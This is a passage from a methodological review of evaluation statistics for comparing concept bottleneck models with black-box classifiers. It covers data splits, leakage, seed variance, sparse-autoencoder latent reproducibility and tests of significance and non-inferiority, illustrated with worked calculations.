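No correction is needed if every repetition uses new data. A simulation can produce as many independent datasets as the researcher wants, and the standard error then shrinks with the square root of their number. Parisini and colleagues generated a new synthetic dataset for each seed in each regime, 600 in all. But if the same ten seeds served all the regimes, datasets with the same seed might share their covariances or task weights, and the 200 results for each condition would carry less information than 200 independent ones. The paper doesn't report how the seeds were assigned.

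It is less clear whether the globe simulation used 50 sets of treasure locations or split one set 50 times. Parisini and colleagues describe generating 8,000 locations for each world and averaging over 50 "independent repetitions", each with a new random map from concepts to activations and a new 75:25 split. If they reused one set, the correction for 50 splits would make the standard errors 4.2 times as large.

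This ambiguity probably matters little for the CBM. Its reported interval implies that accuracy varied by about 15 points between repetitions, while the choice of 2,000 test locations accounts for less than 1 point. Nearly all the variation must come from the new map, the initialisation and the training, and the first two are fresh each time. The black box's accuracy varied by only about 0.9 points, close to the 0.7 expected from the choice of test locations, so the correction could matter there. Stating in the methods section what changes between repetitions would resolve the ambiguity.

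Researchers with a very large real dataset can imitate a simulation by cutting the dataset into separate pieces. The 28,000 headlines, for example, would make ten sets of 2,800, each with its own training and test parts. No headline would appear in two sets, so the ten differences would be independent and an ordinary paired t-test would apply. But each model would train on 2,100 headlines instead of 25,200, so the result would apply to small training sets, which may favour a different model.

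### Keeping the test examples out of training

A repeated split only gives an honest result if the test examples play no part in building the model. This applies to every step that learns from data, including the steps before the training of the final classifier. Researchers should repeat the following steps inside each training set:

- Scaling. They should calculate the average and spread of each activation from the training examples and apply the same numbers to the test examples.
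- The SAE. An SAE trained on the task's own photographs should see only the training part, even though it uses no labels, because its dictionary adapts to the photographs it has to reconstruct.
- The choice of latents. The ranking has to start afresh in each split.
- Concept selection and naming. A language model that names a latent from its most activating photographs should see only training photographs, especially if its annotations then become training targets, as in De Santis and colleagues' model.
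- Tuning. The choice of λ, the learning rate and the number of epochs needs a validation set taken from the training part.

A leak is much more serious when it involves the labels, and cross-validating afterwards won't expose it. Among 312 meaningless yes-or-no attributes for 887 photographs, a typical attribute matches 50% of the labels, but the best will match about 55% by chance. If a researcher picks that attribute first and cross-validates later, it still matches 55% on average across the folds, because the researcher used the test photographs to choose it. Selecting the attribute again in each training set brings the average back to about 50%.

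Parisini and colleagues chose their three bird concepts partly because each was associated with the label and the correlations among them formed the pattern they wanted to study. They don't describe repeating this choice in each fold, so the test photographs probably influenced it. The effect on accuracy is likely to be small, since associations strong enough to be useful would look much the same in 798 photographs as in 887. They also don't say whether they trained a new SAE for each fold, which could affect the frustration score but not the CBM's accuracy.

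Tuning inside every split takes many training runs. With 50 splits, 48 settings and three validation folds per setting, one model needs 50 × 48 × 3 = 7,200 runs before the final ones. This is feasible for small networks on stored activations but not for large ones. Setting aside some examples for tuning at the start, and never using them in the splits, takes fewer runs. Tuning on the first split's training set and reusing those settings for the other splits is not safe, because at 75:25 about three quarters of the test examples in any later split would already have influenced the settings.

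CLIP stays fixed across splits because retraining it for each one is impractical, and its training images from the web may include some of the test photographs. All three models receive the same CLIP activations, so any overlap affects their overall accuracy more than the differences between them. An SAE trained on a large outside collection should also stay fixed across splits, as long as the researcher has removed the task's photographs from that collection.

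### Using the same splits for every model

All the models should train and test on exactly the same splits. An easy test set then raises every model's score, and much of its effect disappears from the difference. Suppose a black box gets 80% of 89 test photographs right and a CBM gets 75%. If the two models used different photographs, the standard error of the difference would be

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 89) = 0.062

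or 6.2 points. Now suppose they used the same photographs, and that only the black box was right on 8% of them and only the CBM on 3%. The difference is still 5 points, but its standard error is

√((0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²) / 89) = 0.035

or 3.5 points. Without pairing, the researcher would need more than three times as many photographs for the same precision.

Two programs with the same seed may still split the data differently, because they may draw random numbers in a different order. It is safer to save the list of examples in each split and load it for every model, which also lets other researchers add a new model to the comparison later. Researchers can also pair synthetic datasets. Parisini and colleagues matched theirs across the independent, reinforcing and opposing conditions, so a difference between conditions doesn't come from one having easier tasks.

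Stratification keeps each class's share about the same in every part. Without it, a class that makes up 10% of 887 photographs would average nine in a fold of 89, but would often have as few as five or as many as thirteen. The majority-class rate would then differ from fold to fold, and accuracy on the rare class would mean little. Parisini and colleagues stratified the bird folds by class. For a CBM, the distribution of concepts is also worth checking, since a fold with almost no solid wing patterns can't be used to test whether the model recognises them.

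### Keeping related examples together

Random splits rely on the examples being independent, but photographs and medical records often are not. A photographer may take several pictures of the same bird within seconds, and a patient may have both knees X-rayed or come back for a second scan. If one of these images is in the training set and another in the test set, a model can get the answer right by recognising the bird or the patient.

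If each patient has five images and the researcher splits the images at random, 75% for training and 25% for testing, a test image has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.25⁴) of sharing a patient with at least one training image, so almost no test image shows how the model would do on a new patient.

A leak of this kind may also affect the models unequally. A black box with 65,793 parameters has plenty of capacity to memorise details of individual birds, while a CBM that must pass its answer through three concept scores has less. The leak could therefore widen the performance gap between them and exaggerate how much readable concepts reduce performance.

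The remedy is to assign whole groups to the training or test set, so that all images of one patient stay together. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* uses "family-aware" folds because relatives in a brain study resemble each other. Where no record links the images, the activations can help find near-duplicates. The researcher compares the activations of every pair of images, looks at the most similar pairs and groups any that show the same scene. A person has to make the final decision, because two different gulls in the same pose may also have very similar activations.

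Grouped data also contain less information than the same number of independent images. Suppose 1,500 test images come from 300 patients with five each, and the model's errors on two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the accuracy is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent images, so the test set is only as informative as 500 independent images. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points instead of 1.0. The number of patients also limits the number of useful splits, and stratification may have to be approximate when a few large groups contain most of a rare class.

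What counts as a group depends on the question. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the 887 gulls and terns come from about 15 species. Folds that mix all the species test whether a model can classify new photographs of species it was trained on. To test whether it has learned what distinguishes gulls from terns in general, a researcher would have to hold out whole species. A model that has memorised individual species could do well on the mixed folds and badly on the held-out species. Testing on held-out species would also give a much less certain estimate, because it would rest on about 15 species rather than 887 photographs.

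## Averaging over independent initialisations

A model's accuracy depends on its starting weights as well as on the data split, so researchers train each model several times and combine the runs. They can average the scores, the predictions or the weights, but only the average score estimates how well the model will do after a single training run.

### Scores, predictions and weights

Averaging the predictions of several runs creates an ensemble, which is a different model and usually a better one. Suppose three black boxes each label 80% of the test photographs correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is correct when at least two of them are, which happens with probability

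0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Real networks share many mistakes, so they gain less than this. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which builds ensembles of language models, found that changing either the starting weights or the order of the training data gives most of the benefit. An ensemble of five black boxes may therefore beat a CBM even if a single black box would not. A fair comparison uses ensembles for both models or for neither.

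Averaging the weights usually ruins the model, because hidden units have no fixed order. Suppose one SAE learns the dictionary vectors (1, 0) for latent 1 and (0, 1) for latent 2, and a second run learns the same vectors in the opposite order. The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both latents, so both features are lost. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an SAE's latents makes its weights look very different without changing its function.

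The concept layer of a CBM is an exception, because the concept list fixes the order of its units. With the linear concept map of Parisini and colleagues, averaging the matrix Q over several runs gives exactly the average of those runs' concept scores.

### Dividing runs between splits and initialisations

Suppose a researcher uses S splits and trains I times on each, with new starting weights every time. Let σ_split be the standard deviation that comes from the choice of split and σ_init the one that comes from the initialisation. Then

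variance of the average = σ_split²/S + σ_init²/(S × I)

Adding initialisations reduces only the second term. The table shows three ways to allocate 20 runs when σ_split is 2 points and σ_init is 1 point.

| Splits | Initialisations per split | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4/1 + 1/20 = 4.05 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 4/4 + 1/20 = 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.25 | 0.5 |

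The formula treats the splits as independent. If their overlap gave the split effects a correlation of 0.25, the standard errors would be 2.0, 1.3 and 1.1, so 20 splits would still be best, but by a smaller margin.

A researcher needs at least two initialisations on some splits to tell a difficult split from an unlucky initialisation. Suppose that in the design with four splits and five initialisations per split, the variance between runs on the same split is 1.0 and the variance between the four split averages is 4.2. Because each average covers five runs, the 4.2 includes a fifth of the initialisation variance. The variance due to the splits themselves, σ_split², is therefore about 4.2 − 1.0/5 = 4.0.

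Several initialisations per split also make sense when a new split is expensive to prepare. If preparing one costs as much as C training runs, the most precise design for a given budget has

I = (σ_init/σ_split) × √C

For example, tuning 48 settings on three validation folds takes 144 runs. With the deviations in the table, I = ½ × 12 = 6.

When two models are compared, σ_split refers to the difference between them, and their initialisation variances add. Giving a black box and a CBM the same seed doesn't cancel any of this variance, because the same random numbers end up in different weights. The model that varies more between initialisations therefore needs more runs. A linear probe with a small penalty on its weights needs only one run per split, because logistic regression trained to convergence then reaches the same solution from any starting point.

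If some seeds do well on every split, reusing the same few seeds throughout gives them an advantage that averaging over more splits won't remove. Using more seeds reduces its effect, and drawing new seeds for every split avoids the problem. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which tests agents in small grid worlds, estimates how much variance comes from the training seed, the map, the combination of seed and map, and evaluation noise, then uses these estimates to decide how many seeds and maps to run.

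### Which sources of chance matter most

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five deep-learning tasks and found that data sampling, initialisation and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) all affected results markedly. They also found that an imperfect estimate, which needed 51 times less computing than the ideal one, came closer to it when they randomised more of these sources.

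Varying more sources of randomness can make the average more precise, even though individual runs then differ more. A source that stays fixed can shift every run by the same unknown amount, and averaging can't remove that shift. Suppose the starting weights and the data order each add independent variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. If both vary over 20 runs, the standard error of the average is √(2/20) = 0.32. If the data order stays fixed, the true standard error is √(1/20 + 1) = 1.02, but the spread between the runs suggests only 1/√20 = 0.22. Fixing the data order therefore makes the average look more precise, although its true standard error is about three times as large.

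Later measurements suggest that the effects of different sources of randomness overlap. For a language model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when the starting weights and the data order both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Either source alone produced nearly the full spread. A small disturbance early in training seems to be enough to send a network towards a different solution. With five models per condition, though, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so these results don't show which source matters more.

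*The FID Lottery* (2026) made the same kind of measurement for an image generator, using FID, a score for image quality. The standard deviation of FID was 0.438 when everything varied, 0.336 when only the random noise used in training varied, 0.294 for only the starting weights and 0.221 for only the data order. Varying the starting weights alone would therefore miss a good part of the uncertainty. If the fixed conditions were typical, the other sources would leave an error of √(0.438² − 0.294²) = 0.32 shared by all the runs.

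The choice of data may matter more than any of these. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.012 between folds and 0.005 between batch orders. However, the fold figure comes from only three folds and rose to 0.031 under a different batch ordering. The ranking of these sources of variation probably depends on the model and dataset, so a short pilot study is a better guide than a published ranking.

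### Seeds that reach only part of the pipeline

Changing the seed does not always change everything researchers think it controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights and the dropout masks, but because of a bug it did not affect the data shuffle. All three runs in each group therefore saw the training data in the same order. The paper describes its error bars as a lower bound, with modestly wider ones expected if the order had also varied. Researchers can catch this mistake by printing the first few training examples for two different seeds.

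Others fix the data order on purpose. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) did so in most of its experiments to load data faster, and describes this as common practice. *Signal and Noise* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by defining seed noise, which comes from the starting weights, separately from data-order noise.

Training twice with the same seed can still produce different networks. *The FID Lottery* trained 24 networks with identical random draws, and rounding differences between several graphics processors still made their weights differ by about 5% to 6% of the weights' size. The paper concludes that the deliberate random draws, rather than these rounding differences, cause most of the variation in scores.

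De Santis and colleagues built a concept bottleneck from an SAE and report an accuracy of 72.75 ± 0.10% on skin lesions, averaged over three seeds with the same annotations. Those annotations depend on the SAE's latents and the names a language model gave them, so the error bar can't include variation from retraining the SAE or renaming its latents. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If 0.10 is their standard deviation and the runs follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.6.

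The error bar also ignores the choice of test images. The test set has about 1,500, which alone gives a standard error of

√(0.7275 × 0.2725 / 1,500) = 0.011

or 1.1 points (this calculation is not in the paper). That is 11 times the reported figure. The model's 8.2-point lead over the best other CBM is large enough to survive this, but its lead is less secure when accuracy is averaged over six levels of sparsity. There it scores 75.51 ± 0.08% against 72.61%. The difference of 2.9 points is 36 times the error bar but only 1.8 times the standard error of 1.6 points that would apply if the two models made unrelated mistakes. Both models saw the same images, so the true standard error is probably smaller, but the seeds can't show by how much.

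Repeating more of the pipeline would cost little on this dataset, since naming and annotating a fresh set of 73 concepts would cost roughly $12, at about $0.16 per concept. Retraining the black box also matters, because its accuracy is reported without an error bar.

The choice of test examples isn't always the largest source of uncertainty. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) compares the standard deviation between seeds with the half-width of a bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the data. In one comparison, the seed deviation was 5.1 times the half-width. With five seeds, an interval that took the seeds into account no longer excluded zero, and the paper estimates that excluding zero would take eight seeds. In other comparisons, the half-width was 1.2 to 1.8 times the seed deviation, and the paper calls the seed deviation negligible. But the half-width of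 a 95% interval is about two standard errors, so the seed deviation was still larger than the standard error and would matter to anyone who trained only once.

### Failed runs

An average can also hide a few runs that went badly wrong. In the flat version of the buried-treasure task, the CBM of Parisini and colleagues had an average accuracy of 0.811 over 50 runs, with a 95% interval from 0.759 to 0.862. If the interval comes from a t-distribution, its half-width of 0.0515 implies a standard deviation of

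0.0515 / 2.01 × √50 = 0.18

The same calculation gives 0.007 for the black box.

Some runs must have scored far below the mean of 0.811, because the standard deviation is 0.18 and no run can score much above the majority-class rate of 0.879, which is the best possible accuracy on this task. If every run either reached 0.879 or failed with one fixed accuracy, the mean and standard deviation would imply about six failures out of 50, each with an accuracy of roughly 0.33. The real distribution is surely more varied, but it must have a long tail of poor runs.

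The paired comparison between the globe and the flat world supports the same conclusion. Parisini and colleagues estimate the typical difference in CBM accuracy as 0.013, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.018. If all the runs varied as much as the standard deviations imply, the interval would be more than ten times as wide. The estimate is also close to the 0.015 difference between the two worlds' majority-class rates. Most CBMs probably matched the majority-class rate, as the black boxes did, and a minority of failures probably caused most of the seven-point shortfall.

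The failures may come from the task head, because the error on the concepts varied little between runs. The head has three parameters, and each can move by about 0.36 in about 360 updates with a learning rate of 0.001. A head that starts with large positive weights would output "yes" for almost every input, and training could end before this is corrected. If this guess is right, training for longer or starting the head at zero would remove the failures.

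A median is less sensitive to failed runs than a mean. With six failures out of 50, the median would stay near 0.88 while the mean fell to 0.81. But a model that fails in 40% of its runs can have the same median as one that never fails. A plot with one dot per run shows both the typical result and the failures, and takes up little more space than an error bar.

Whether to count the failures depends on how people will use the model. If they would notice a failed run and train again, the average over successful runs describes what they will get, and researchers should also report the extra training. If they would use whatever came out of a single run, the average should include the failures.

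Researchers should decide what counts as a failure before seeing any test results, and apply the same rule to every model. For the flat world, a run could count as failed if its final training loss on the labels is above 0.37, the loss from ignoring the input and always giving "yes" a probability of 12.1%. Researchers would replace that run with the next seed on a list and report how many runs they replaced. *Memory or a Clock?* used such a list, with 30 seeds written into a plan file before any run started.

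Dropping bad runs after seeing their scores biases the average even when no run has failed. If 50 runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, removing the worst five raises the average by about 0.4 points. Doing this for only one of two equally good models would make that model look better than the other.

### Latents that change with the seed

Researchers can average an SAE's readout accuracy over several runs, but each run may get that accuracy from different latents. Latent 17 might respond to white feathers in one run and to open water in the next, whereas a CBM's unit for white upperparts has the same intended meaning in every run.

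To measure how often latents recur, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. The researchers then paired the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

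Matching each latent to its nearest partner can give two latents the same partner. In this invented example, both latents of run A are closest to latent B1.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.20, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm returns the second pairing.

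Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the dictionary vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both runs of the algorithm gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in the model's 768-dimensional activation space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

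Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features, and its failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the activations don't contain it.

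Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on activations from GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear:

reappearance rate = (other SAEs with a matching latent) / 95

They counted a latent as matched if its dictionary vector had a similarity of at least 0.7 to at least one vector in the other SAE. This method is simpler than one-to-one pairing but gave nearly identical matches. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares three types of SAE with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

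| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found an average reappearance rate of about 75% for their TopK SAEs, compared with 42% in Paulo and Belrose. These rates are hard to compare directly because the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the dictionary vectors to match, not the encoder weights.

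The unstable latents also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and responded more often to surface details such as word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in activity, but switching off the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more. A readout's accuracy may therefore be fairly steady across seeds even when many latents are unstable.

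Checking whether latents recur across runs also exposes a problem that their descriptions can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but some still got high scores for how well a description predicted their activity. Anyone making a claim about a particular latent should therefore check both that its description fits and that it recurs in other runs.

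### Reproducibility and the amount of data

More training data makes latents more reproducible, but slowly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a variant of TopK on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met the criterion used by Paulo and Belrose rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. Reconstruction and probing accuracy were already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, so two SAEs can perform similarly well with almost entirely different latents.

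These percentages may be too high for SAEs that start from different weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them both latents have the same index. With independent starts, at most about one pair in 16,000 would share an index by chance, so the SAEs probably shared their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed, so matches between them may partly reflect the shared start.

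More data may never make every latent reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs converge on the same latents under certain conditions, including that the best possible dictionary is unique. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% of the dictionary, even after training on 10 billion tokens.

The evidence is mixed on whether the SAE for the gull and tern photographs would be reproducible across seeds. It has only 300 latents and uses ReLU with a sparsity penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries and this type of SAE are more reproducible. But 887 photographs are very little data. The frustration score depends on individual dictionary vectors, so Parisini and colleagues would need to train several SAEs with different seeds on the same fold to show how much the score changes.

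### Comparing subspaces

Latents can fail to match even when two SAEs have found the same region of activation space. Suppose one run has four perpendicular dictionary vectors, and a second run has these four, written in terms of the first run's vectors:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Every vector in one run has a similarity of ½ or −½ to every vector in the other, so no pair reaches 0.7. Yet both sets span the same four-dimensional space, so each can represent anything the other can if weights may be positive or negative.

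To detect this, a researcher finds the r directions that best summarise a group of dictionary vectors from run A, using a singular value decomposition. The overlap is the share of run B's vectors that lies within the space these directions span:

overlap = Σ‖Pd‖² / Σ‖d‖²

Here P projects a vector onto run A's r-dimensional space, and the sums are over the corresponding group of dictionary vectors d in run B. If run A's directions capture nearly as much of run B's vectors as run B's own best r directions do, the two runs have found the same subspace.

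Gerasimov and colleagues found this for both stable and unstable latents. They suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up a shared space. In a simulation, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane within a 32-dimensional space. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, although they acknowledge that it may not account for every unstable latent in a real model.

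The larger the subspace, the less a match between two runs shows. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the unstable latents effectively occupy 59% to 65% of the dimensions. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of any set of vectors on average, so the overlap must be well above that to show that two runs agree. A shared subspace also doesn't give people a stable set of features to name, and those features are the main reason for using an SAE in a comparison with a CBM.

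Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more reproducible SAE by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE of the same size. But building it requires training many SAEs, so the black box and the CBM should get similar extra compute, for example to train their own ensembles.

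## Testing the difference and reporting it

A three-point gap between a black box and a CBM may be due to chance. Researchers judge this with a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good. They usually call the gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value depends on what they count as one independent repetition, which may be a test photograph, a split of the data or a training run.

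### What counts as one repetition

McNemar's test compares two trained models on the same photographs, using only those that exactly one model labels correctly. Suppose that in a fold of 89 photographs, only the black box is right on seven and only the CBM on three. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these ten photographs. The chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to three would then be 352/1,024 = 0.34, so this gap of 4.5 points is weak evidence that the models differ in accuracy.

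The bootstrap also treats each test example as the unit. The researcher draws 89 photographs at random, with repeats allowed, from the 89 in the fold, keeps both models' answers for each photograph together, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the gaps give a confidence interval. If patients have several photographs each, the researcher draws patients instead. Neither method covers the variation from retraining, but *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) extends the bootstrap by drawing from five training seeds as well as from the test items.

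The corrected t-test uses the split as its unit of analysis. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a case with 50 splits in which correcting for shared examples raises the p-value from 0.000055 to 0.091.

Researchers often apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the folds of a cross-validation. The test replaces the differences between two models with their ranks, so one extreme fold has less influence. *Time for a change* (2016) notes that the test assumes the differences are independent and symmetrically distributed.

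The unit of the test can also be the training seed. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trains both models with each of three seeds and checks how often randomly flipping the signs of the three differences gives an average as large as the real one. Gains of 0.6 to 1.8 points were never significant, but no gain could be significant with three seeds, because three differences have only eight sign patterns and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. Du expects the method to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but the smallest possible p-value with five is 2/32 = 0.063. Significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six seeds, which allow a p-value as low as 2/64 = 0.031.

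| Test | Unit of repetition | Main gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Test photograph | Variation from retraining |
| Bootstrap over test examples | Test photograph or patient | Variation from retraining |
| Corrected t-test | Split | Allows for shared examples only approximately |
| Wilcoxon test over folds | Fold | Dependence between folds |
| Sign-flip test over seeds | Training run | Choice of training and test photographs |

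Researchers often ignore the dependence between folds, which produces too many false positives. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies that compared models by cross-validation and described their test clearly. Of these, 97% used a test that assumes independent folds. The researchers then simulated pairs of equally good models. With one round of ten-fold cross-validation, ordinary paired t-tests and Wilcoxon tests found a significant difference in about 19% of comparisons instead of the expected 5%. With 30 rounds, the rate rose to 77%.

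Pooling the individual predictions from all the folds made the problem worse, raising the rate on one dataset from 24% to 38%. McNemar's test and the simple bootstrap are therefore safest with two fixed models and a test set that was not used to develop either model.

Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which changes cross-validation to produce pairs of independent results. This lets researchers estimate the variance and the correlation between folds separately. SHARP had the best overall balance of false positives and sensitivity among the tests they tried, though they designed both the test and the simulations.

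### Ten folds and a p-value of 0.0488

With ten folds, the Wilcoxon test is simple enough to do by hand. The researcher ranks the ten differences by size from 1 to 10, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The two sums total 55, and if either is small, nearly all the large differences have the same sign.

If the models were equally good and the folds independent, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of patterns at least as lopsided as the observed one. If the smaller of the two observed rank sums is 8, then 25 patterns have a negative rank sum of 8 or less and another 25 have a positive rank sum of 8 or less, so p = 50/1,024 = 0.0488.

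| Smaller rank sum | Patterns in one direction | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 19 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.049 |
| 9 | 33 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 43 | 0.084 |

Parisini and colleagues report p = 0.0488 for both of their real tasks, sarcasm and birds. This p-value is for the fall in the frustration score when the CBM learns a third concept, not for a gain in accuracy. It is the largest value below 0.05 that the test can give with ten folds.

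A small difference in one fold could have changed the test's conclusion. Suppose frustration fell in nine folds and rose in the one with the third-largest change. That fold has rank 8, so the smaller rank sum is 8. If frustration had also risen in the fold with the smallest change, the sum would have been 9 and the p-value 0.064.

The averages also overstate the typical effect on the sarcasm task. Frustration fell by 0.039 on average, but the paper's estimate of the typical fall, which is less sensitive to extreme folds, is 0.003, so a few folds must account for most of the average. For birds, the typical fall is 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.00005 to 0.122, so the true effect could be close to zero.

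The result is still some evidence, because the two tasks use separate data and agree in direction. If each test had a false-positive rate of 19%, as in the simulations of Zeng and colleagues, the chance of two false positives in the same direction would be 0.19²/2 = 0.018. This figure is rough because the true rate for the frustration score is unknown and Parisini and colleagues chose concepts that formed the pattern they wanted to study. We can reasonably conclude that the third concept tended to lower frustration on these two tasks, but not by how much.

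### Why a large p-value does not show equality

On the bird task, adding the third concept did not improve accuracy significantly (p = 0.097), but the estimated gain was 12.7 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 26.2. Reading "no significant difference" as "equally accurate" would mean dismissing what may be a large improvement. Small studies rarely find significant differences, so under that reading a researcher could make a CBM look as good as a black box by testing it on fewer photographs.

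A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims the CBM is good enough. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, it starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by more than a margin m, and the data have to contradict this:

assumption to reject: CBM accuracy − black-box accuracy ≤ −m

claim: CBM accuracy − black-box accuracy > −m

The CBM passes if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is above −m. This is the same as a one-sided test at the 0.025 level. The table shows four invented results with a margin of 2 points.

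| 95% interval for CBM minus black box | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 0.9 | No significant difference | Non-inferior |
| −1.7 to −0.3 | CBM significantly worse | Non-inferior |
| −6.0 to 4.0 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| −5.0 to −3.0 | CBM significantly worse | Not shown |

In the second row, the CBM is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin. The ordinary test gives the same result for the first and third rows, although only the first supports using the CBM.

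Researchers have to fix the margin before seeing the results, based on how much accuracy the user could accept losing. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets a 2-point margin in advance and uses it for every later accuracy comparison. It recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than having a person review the case. Its paired intervals extend about one point to each side, so a 2-point margin was realistic.

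*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* instead calculates the margin as half the benefit of an established method or twice the standard error of a baseline, whichever is larger. Half the benefit can be far too generous for a classifier. If a black box gets 80% on the sarcasm task, where always giving the most common answer gets 54%, a CBM could score 13 points lower and still pass. Tying the margin to the standard error is also risky, because a noisier experiment then gets a larger margin, which is easier to meet.

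A margin can also be relative. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) tests the typical proportional change with a version of the Wilcoxon test. A limit of 10% more mistakes would let an error rate rise from 5% to 5.5%, or from 40% to 44%.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, ran a non-inferiority test on a readable model, an explainable boosting machine. This model adds up a separate curve for each answer plus terms for some pairs of answers. They used health-survey answers from 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack, and set a margin of 0.005 in AUC beforehand. After they removed two answers that gave away a heart diagnosis, the readable model had an AUC of 0.8430 and was non-inferior to all nine alternatives, the best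 of which had an AUC of 0.8440.

All ten models were within 0.0045 of one another, though, and even logistic regression reached 0.8405. The result is therefore better evidence about this questionnaire than about readable models in general. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute accuracy on this task mainly to the choice of inputs. The survey answers were also meaningful before any training, whereas a CBM has to extract its concepts from a photograph.

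### A case where the interval supports equality

In their synthetic experiment, Parisini and colleagues needed to show that frustration had not made the task harder. They compared black-box accuracy under opposing concepts and under reinforcing ones, and cited p = 0.13 as evidence of no difference. That p-value alone can't establish that the accuracies were the same, but the interval in their supplementary data nearly does. The estimated gain was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.48.

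The interval rules out a typical loss of more than about 0.05 points, so the black box would pass a non-inferiority test with almost any sensible margin. The whole interval also lies within half a point of zero, which supports the stronger claim of equivalence, that the difference is small in both directions. In the same comparison, the CBM's accuracy typically fell by 1.6 points (interval 1.0 to 2.3).

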